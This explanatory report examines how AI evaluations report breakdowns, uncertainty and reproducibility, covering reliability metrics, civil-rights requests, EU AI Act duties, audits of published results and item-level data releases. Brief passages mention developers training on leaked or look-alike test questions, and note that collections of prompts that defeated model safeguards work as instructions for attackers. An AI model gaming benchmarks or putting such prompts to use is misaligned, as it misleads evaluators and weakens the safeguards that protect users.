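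The Princeton researchers want reports to include separate scores for four aspects of reliability: whether an agent behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with reworded instructions and technical faults, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how much damage its failures do. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly, so buyers cannot infer reliability from accuracy.

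Civil rights groups asked NIST for results broken down by protected class in areas such as housing, lending, employment and healthcare. The request is in the National Fair Housing Alliance's (NFHA) *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other organisations also signed. NFHA had applied the draft guidance to models that recommend homes to buyers, looking for signs that they steered people by race. It concluded that the most important decision is what to measure, because a well-run evaluation can still miss a harm it wasn't designed to detect. NFHA's staff also read the raw data and found invented facts and faulty prompts that automated scoring had missed.

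Each request is reasonable on its own, but meeting all of them would require many tables. The letter lists seven protected characteristics, including race, religion and disability. Combined with Princeton's four aspects of reliability, these make 28 breakdowns for every benchmark, not counting combinations of characteristics.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a blog post on the website of Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), is part of a series by members of the NAAIMES network. It recommends that evaluators state the purpose of the evaluation, the method, the model's settings, the limits of the results and any conflict of interest, such as a business relationship with the developer. It also recommends confidence intervals in almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval from 74% to 89%, so a second model with 87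 correct answers may be no better. Even if the second model had answered every question that the first got right and four more, the difference would not be significant at the usual 5% level, because an exact McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.125.

The guide from NAAIMES itself tells evaluators to check whether the ability they want to measure has several components, and to measure these separately or at least prevent them from distorting the score. But it leaves the interpretation of results out of its scope. The documents compare as follows:

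| Document | Breakdowns and averages | Uncertainty | Limitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalCards | One score per benchmark, and a list of languages tested | No field | Developer's footnotes |
| Evaluation Cards | A place for each part of a benchmark | Flags differences above 5% between reports, without allowing for chance | A field for known limitations |
| NIST's draft | Suggests item-level results beside the aggregate | Asks evaluators to quantify it | Asks for qualified claims |
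| ISED's post | No request for subset scores | Intervals for almost all evaluations | Asks for limits, sources of error and conflicts of interest |
| NAAIMES guide | Components of an ability measured separately | Power analysis when choosing a benchmark | Asks evaluators to discuss how well the benchmark measures the ability |

An evaluator could therefore satisfy ISED with a headline score, an interval and a good account of the limitations, and could complete the EvalCards form with a list of scores that have no intervals. To meet the needs of a company like the railway, the evaluator would have to combine the list of languages from EvalCards, the intervals from ISED and the item-level results from NIST, then add scores for the subsets that matter to passengers.

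### Accuracy for groups of people in EU law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers accuracy for particular groups in its rules on high-risk systems. These include software that filters job applications, assesses creditworthiness or grades students, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The railway's assistant would probably fall outside this category, since the Act does not list answering questions about refunds and timetables as a high-risk use.

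The provider of a high-risk system has to write two documents relevant to breakdowns. The first, a technical file for the authorities, must include the system's overall expected accuracy and its degrees of accuracy for the "specific persons or groups of persons" on which the provider intends it to be used. The second, the instructions for organisations that use the system, must state its level of accuracy and the metrics, but its performance for those groups only "when appropriate". A company that buys software to screen applicants may therefore receive less detail than a regulator who asks for the file.

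The wording covers the people on whom an organisation uses the system, such as job applicants, and only incidentally the people who type the prompts, such as recruiters. The Act does not list the groups, set a minimum number of test cases for each, or prescribe a method for calculating uncertainty. One provider could therefore meet the duty with thousands of cases in each group and another with a dozen.

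Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, have had separate duties since 2 August 2025. They must evaluate their models, including with adversarial tests, in which evaluators try to provoke harmful behaviour. According to NAAIMES, the EU's code of practice for these providers requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the results reflect the ability being tested, not flaws in the test), external validity (the results carry over to real conditions) and reproducibility (repeating the work gives the same results). These duties concern large-scale risks and do not include reporting accuracy by group.

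The dates for high-risk systems are less settled. The Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 for most of them and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Since the timetable has been under revision, a company should check the date for its system in the current consolidated text of the Act.

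### Two audits of published results

In an early audit, Gehrmann and colleagues checked 66 papers from 2021 language-technology conferences for 29 practices that they recommend. On average, a practice appeared in 27% of the papers. While 84% of the papers gave results on several datasets, only one added to a dataset's documentation. About 13 papers (19.7%) gave disaggregated results, fewer than the 29.2% that discussed limitations.

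This audit checked whether a paper contained a breakdown, but not whether the subsets suited the system's purpose or had enough items to support a conclusion, so the share of papers with a useful breakdown was probably lower. The papers dealt with tasks such as translation and summarisation, and the figures do not describe the reports companies publish with new chatbots.

The audit by Reuel and colleagues is much larger and uses software instead of human readers. Their system gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, contributed by 30 organisations. It then checked each record for missing information.

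One check was for the settings needed to rerun a test. For most benchmarks, the system looked for only the temperature and the maximum answer length. For agent benchmarks, it also looked for the evaluation's plan and limits. At least one setting was missing from 48,698 of 50,461 results (96.5%), and every result from an agent benchmark lacked both the plan and the limits. For the 180 combinations of model and benchmark with results from both developers and outsiders, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

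The list leaves out the random seed and the hardware, which can also affect a result, so some of the remaining 3.5% may be impossible to reproduce exactly. The software also works from structured records, many of which come from leaderboards and testing programs. If a developer gave the temperature in a long report and nobody copied it into such a record, the setting may count as missing. The 96.5% is best read as the share of results that a reader cannot repeat from the shared records alone.

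A second check measured how many of the 28 fields were filled in for each benchmark. The median was 10.7%, or three fields. The score and its type were always present, and the link to a plan registered in advance was always empty. Some of the gaps are due to how the data was collected. Much of the background information comes from a tool that automatically writes summary cards for benchmarks, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card. The median benchmark had none, so its low figure does not prove that its creators documented it badly.

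The third check was for independent confirmation. For 98.2% of the 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Scores that only the developer had reported were most common for tests of agents (15.1%) and general ability (12.5%), and rare for safety tests (0.8%). Reuel and colleagues point out that independent results are scarcest where differences between reports would matter.

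Where more than one party had reported a result, the scores often disagreed, but the rate depends on which results are counted. Scores differed by more than 5% in 7.2% of all the combinations with several reporters, and in 94 (51.9%) of the 181 groups of results in which different organisations' scores could be compared on one metric. The second figure is the better guide to how often comparable scores disagree, though it rests on few cases. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance. A year's AIME has 30 questions, so two answers amount to 6.7 points, and two careful evaluators could easily exceed the threshold.

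None of these figures measures how often reports give scores by subset, and a record could pass all three checks with only a headline score. The collection also over-represents English benchmarks and leading models, so it is weak evidence about reporting for other languages, where breakdowns may matter most. The two audits do not establish a trend from 2021 to 2026 because they covered different kinds of publication and checked for different things.

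### What readers could find out about three models

Dhar and colleagues searched technical reports, model cards, announcements and developer documentation for three models released between late 2024 and spring 2025, and entered what they found in the EvalCards form. The models were Ai2's OLMo 2 7B Instruct, Alibaba's Qwen3 4B Base and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Information | OLMo 2 7B Instruct | Qwen3 4B Base | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
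|---|---|---|---|
| Languages tested | English | 63, pieced together from the benchmarks | Not found |
| Ability benchmarks with a score | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Of these, benchmarks with a known metric | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Safety results | One average over six datasets | None found | None found |
| Outside risk assessment | None found | None found | None found |

OLMo 2 had the most complete documentation, but its developers published only an average safety score, 80.6, across six datasets. If the datasets count equally and are scored from 0 to 100, a model could get that average while scoring zero on one of them, since five perfect scores and a zero would average 83.3. Dhar and colleagues could not tell from the average whether the model was weak on toxicity, bias or hallucination. The developers must have had the six scores to calculate the average, and could have published them in one more line of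 a table.

The Qwen3 announcement said the model was trained in 119 languages but did not identify those in which it had been tested. The researchers found 63 by looking up the languages in each benchmark. A user therefore has no evidence of any test in at least 56 languages, and the form shows no separate scores for the other 63. Google's documentation likewise listed the languages that Gemini was "trained to work on". One of its benchmarks, for speech translation, covers 21 languages with a single score of 39.2, so a Welsh speaker and a Spanish speaker would see the same number however well the model performs in each language.

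The Qwen3 card also lists scores of 25.0% and 19.1% on two years of the AIME. With 30 questions a year, the uncertainty about a score of 25% on similar questions could be as much as 15 points either way, so the two results are compatible with equal ability. The card gives neither the number of questions nor an interval, so readers who do not know the length of the exam cannot tell this.

Dhar and colleagues chose these models as illustrations, and three cases cannot represent the whole industry. "Not found" means their search turned up nothing public, though the developer may well have run the tests. Two of the three are small models, and companies often publish far longer system cards with their largest models, but a longer card does not necessarily report breakdowns. Readers can check any card for the parts that make up each average, the number of items in each part, the width of each part's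 interval, and the languages in which the model was tested.

### Letting readers choose their own breakdown

An evaluator can't report every breakdown that readers will need, but readers can make their own if the evaluator publishes the item-level data. For the railway's assistant, the file would have one line for each try at each question, with the question's language, topic and length, and the score. Suppose a travel agency finds that 70% of its customers' questions are about refunds (an invented case). By weighting the score for each topic by that topic's share of its customers' questions, the agency can estimate that it should expect an accuracy of 65% instead of the company's headline score of 82%.

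*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that item-level data files should accompany every published score wherever the law and ethics allow. The paper comes from the project behind OpenEval, the repository that Jiang and colleagues describe. It reports that OpenEval holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items, whereas Jiang and colleagues, in their version of the argument, count 8 million responses to 225,000 items. The number of models that have answered the questions in a dataset ranges from 11 to 252. Each record stores the original question separately from the exact text the model received, because changing the prompt can change the result.

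One of the project's analyses covers a task from bAbI, an older set of reasoning tests, that is meant to measure simple deduction. A typical item states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped items that the same models tended to get right, which produced three groups. The correct answer was "sheep" for all 240 items in the first group, "wolf" for 326 of 329 in the second, and "mouse" or "cat" for 446 of 452 in the third. So the models' results depended partly on which animal they were inclined to name. A model that leans towards "wolf", perhaps because people often fear wolves, would do well on the second group without deducing anything. A breakdown by the animal in the answer reveals this, but an evaluator is unlikely to think of it in advance.

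The same method gave a different picture of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Differences between models followed four kinds of thinking more closely than they followed subjects such as physics and psychology, the obvious way to break down the scores. The researchers describe the four kinds as multi-step calculation, recall of specialist facts, explanation of concepts, and judgement about particular cases. Two psychology questions could depend on different kinds. GPT-5 suggested the descriptions and people revised them, so the names are provisional. As a check, the researchers compared models' scores on each kind of question with their scores on two other benchmarks of difficult reasoning, and the results broadly matched their expectations.

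Every Eval Ever, which launched in February 2026, aims to make it easier to combine results from different testing programs, each of which has its own file format. The project provides a common format for both totals and item-level results, a public collection of records, and software that converts the output of three widely used programs. Each record states whether the developer, an outsider or both together ran the test. Reuel and colleagues took the results for their audit from this collection. The format has a field for temperature, but 93.9% of the audited results had no temperature recorded.

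Item-level data cannot replace the evaluator's own breakdown. Many readers lack the time or skill to analyse thousands of records, and those who do analyse them will find some striking gaps by chance if they try enough subsets. Readers also depend on the evaluator's labels, so if nobody recorded which questions came from wheelchair users, they cannot calculate a score for that group. The evaluator still needs to choose and report the most important subsets, and readers with other questions can use the item-level data.

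### Objections to releasing item-level data

Critics worry most about contamination, since later models may train on public test questions. The OpenEval paper argues that secrecy also makes contamination harder to prevent and detect. Developers can filter known questions out of their training data, and outsiders with item-level results can check whether a model does suspiciously well on them. The paper also accepts partial measures, such as keeping some questions secret, giving access only to approved people, or publishing after a fixed delay.

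The filtering argument holds only if developers want to filter. ISED also notes that a developer can use released questions to generate similar ones and train on those, which a search for exact copies would miss. It concludes that evaluators can reduce the risk substantially only by withholding a large part of the test. They can then use the withheld part as a control to spot models that have trained on the public part.

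The dispute is easier to resolve once evaluators separate the parts of an item-level record, which carry different risks:

| What evaluators publish | What readers can do with it | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Item numbers, labels and scores | Compute other breakdowns and intervals, and compare two models item by item | Nothing of the questions' wording |
| The model's answers as well | Check the scoring | Hints about the questions, and any harmful answers |
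| The questions and correct answers as well | Find ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys | The whole test |

The first row is enough for the travel agency's calculation, and it would also have let readers see how OLMo 2 did on each of its six safety datasets. The railway company could publish that much for all 400 questions and the full text of only 100. Comparing scores on the 100 public questions and the 300 secret ones would then be a fairly crude control. With scores of about 80%, chance alone can produce a gap of up to 9 points, so only a larger gap would be a warning sign. The public questions would also have to be chosen at random, since otherwise they might be easier.

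Without the full text of a question, outsiders can see that something about it is odd, but they cannot tell whether it is faulty or whether a test of deduction really measures a preference for certain animals. Evaluators can make up for this by publishing the full questions when they retire a benchmark, since contamination no longer matters then.

Misuse is a more serious objection for some tests. Questions that test knowledge about weapons may themselves be dangerous, and a collection of prompts that defeated a model's safeguards is a set of instructions for attackers. For these tests, ISED recommends describing how the evaluators built and checked the dataset, with invented examples if necessary, and sharing the rest only with people who have a legitimate need. It distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, who needs the full details to fix the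 weakness. For a test of refusals, as with the chatbot that refuses less often in one language, even labels and scores may be too much to publish.

The OpenEval paper mentions legal and ethical limits but does not discuss privacy, which matters whenever items come from real users. Passengers' emails to the railway contain names, booking numbers and sometimes details of a disability. Removing the names may not be enough, because a combination of labels can identify someone. If the file contains a single Portuguese question about step-free access at a small station, the station's staff may know who asked it. Evaluators can write new questions modelled on the real ones, ask the users for permission, or publish broader labels, though broader labels remove some of the breakdowns that readers might want. Questions that experts wrote from scratch raise none of these problems.

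The effort involved is the weakest of the objections for a single evaluation, because the model has already produced the answers and the software has already scored them. The evaluators only have to convert, check and upload the records. Maintaining a shared repository for years and persuading many groups to contribute takes more resources, as the project behind OpenEval acknowledges. Publishing agent records also takes more work than publishing chatbot records, because a transcript can run to many pages and may contain passwords or other people's data.

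Agent transcripts can also be the most valuable records. The Princeton researchers had a language model check every step agents took on τ-bench against a list of rules. The most common violation in all models was a wrong charge or refund, which the final accuracy scores did not show. Evaluators who lack the resources to prepare transcripts for release can still publish the labels and scores. For the railway's assistant, which had three tries at each of 400 questions, that file would have 1,200 lines.
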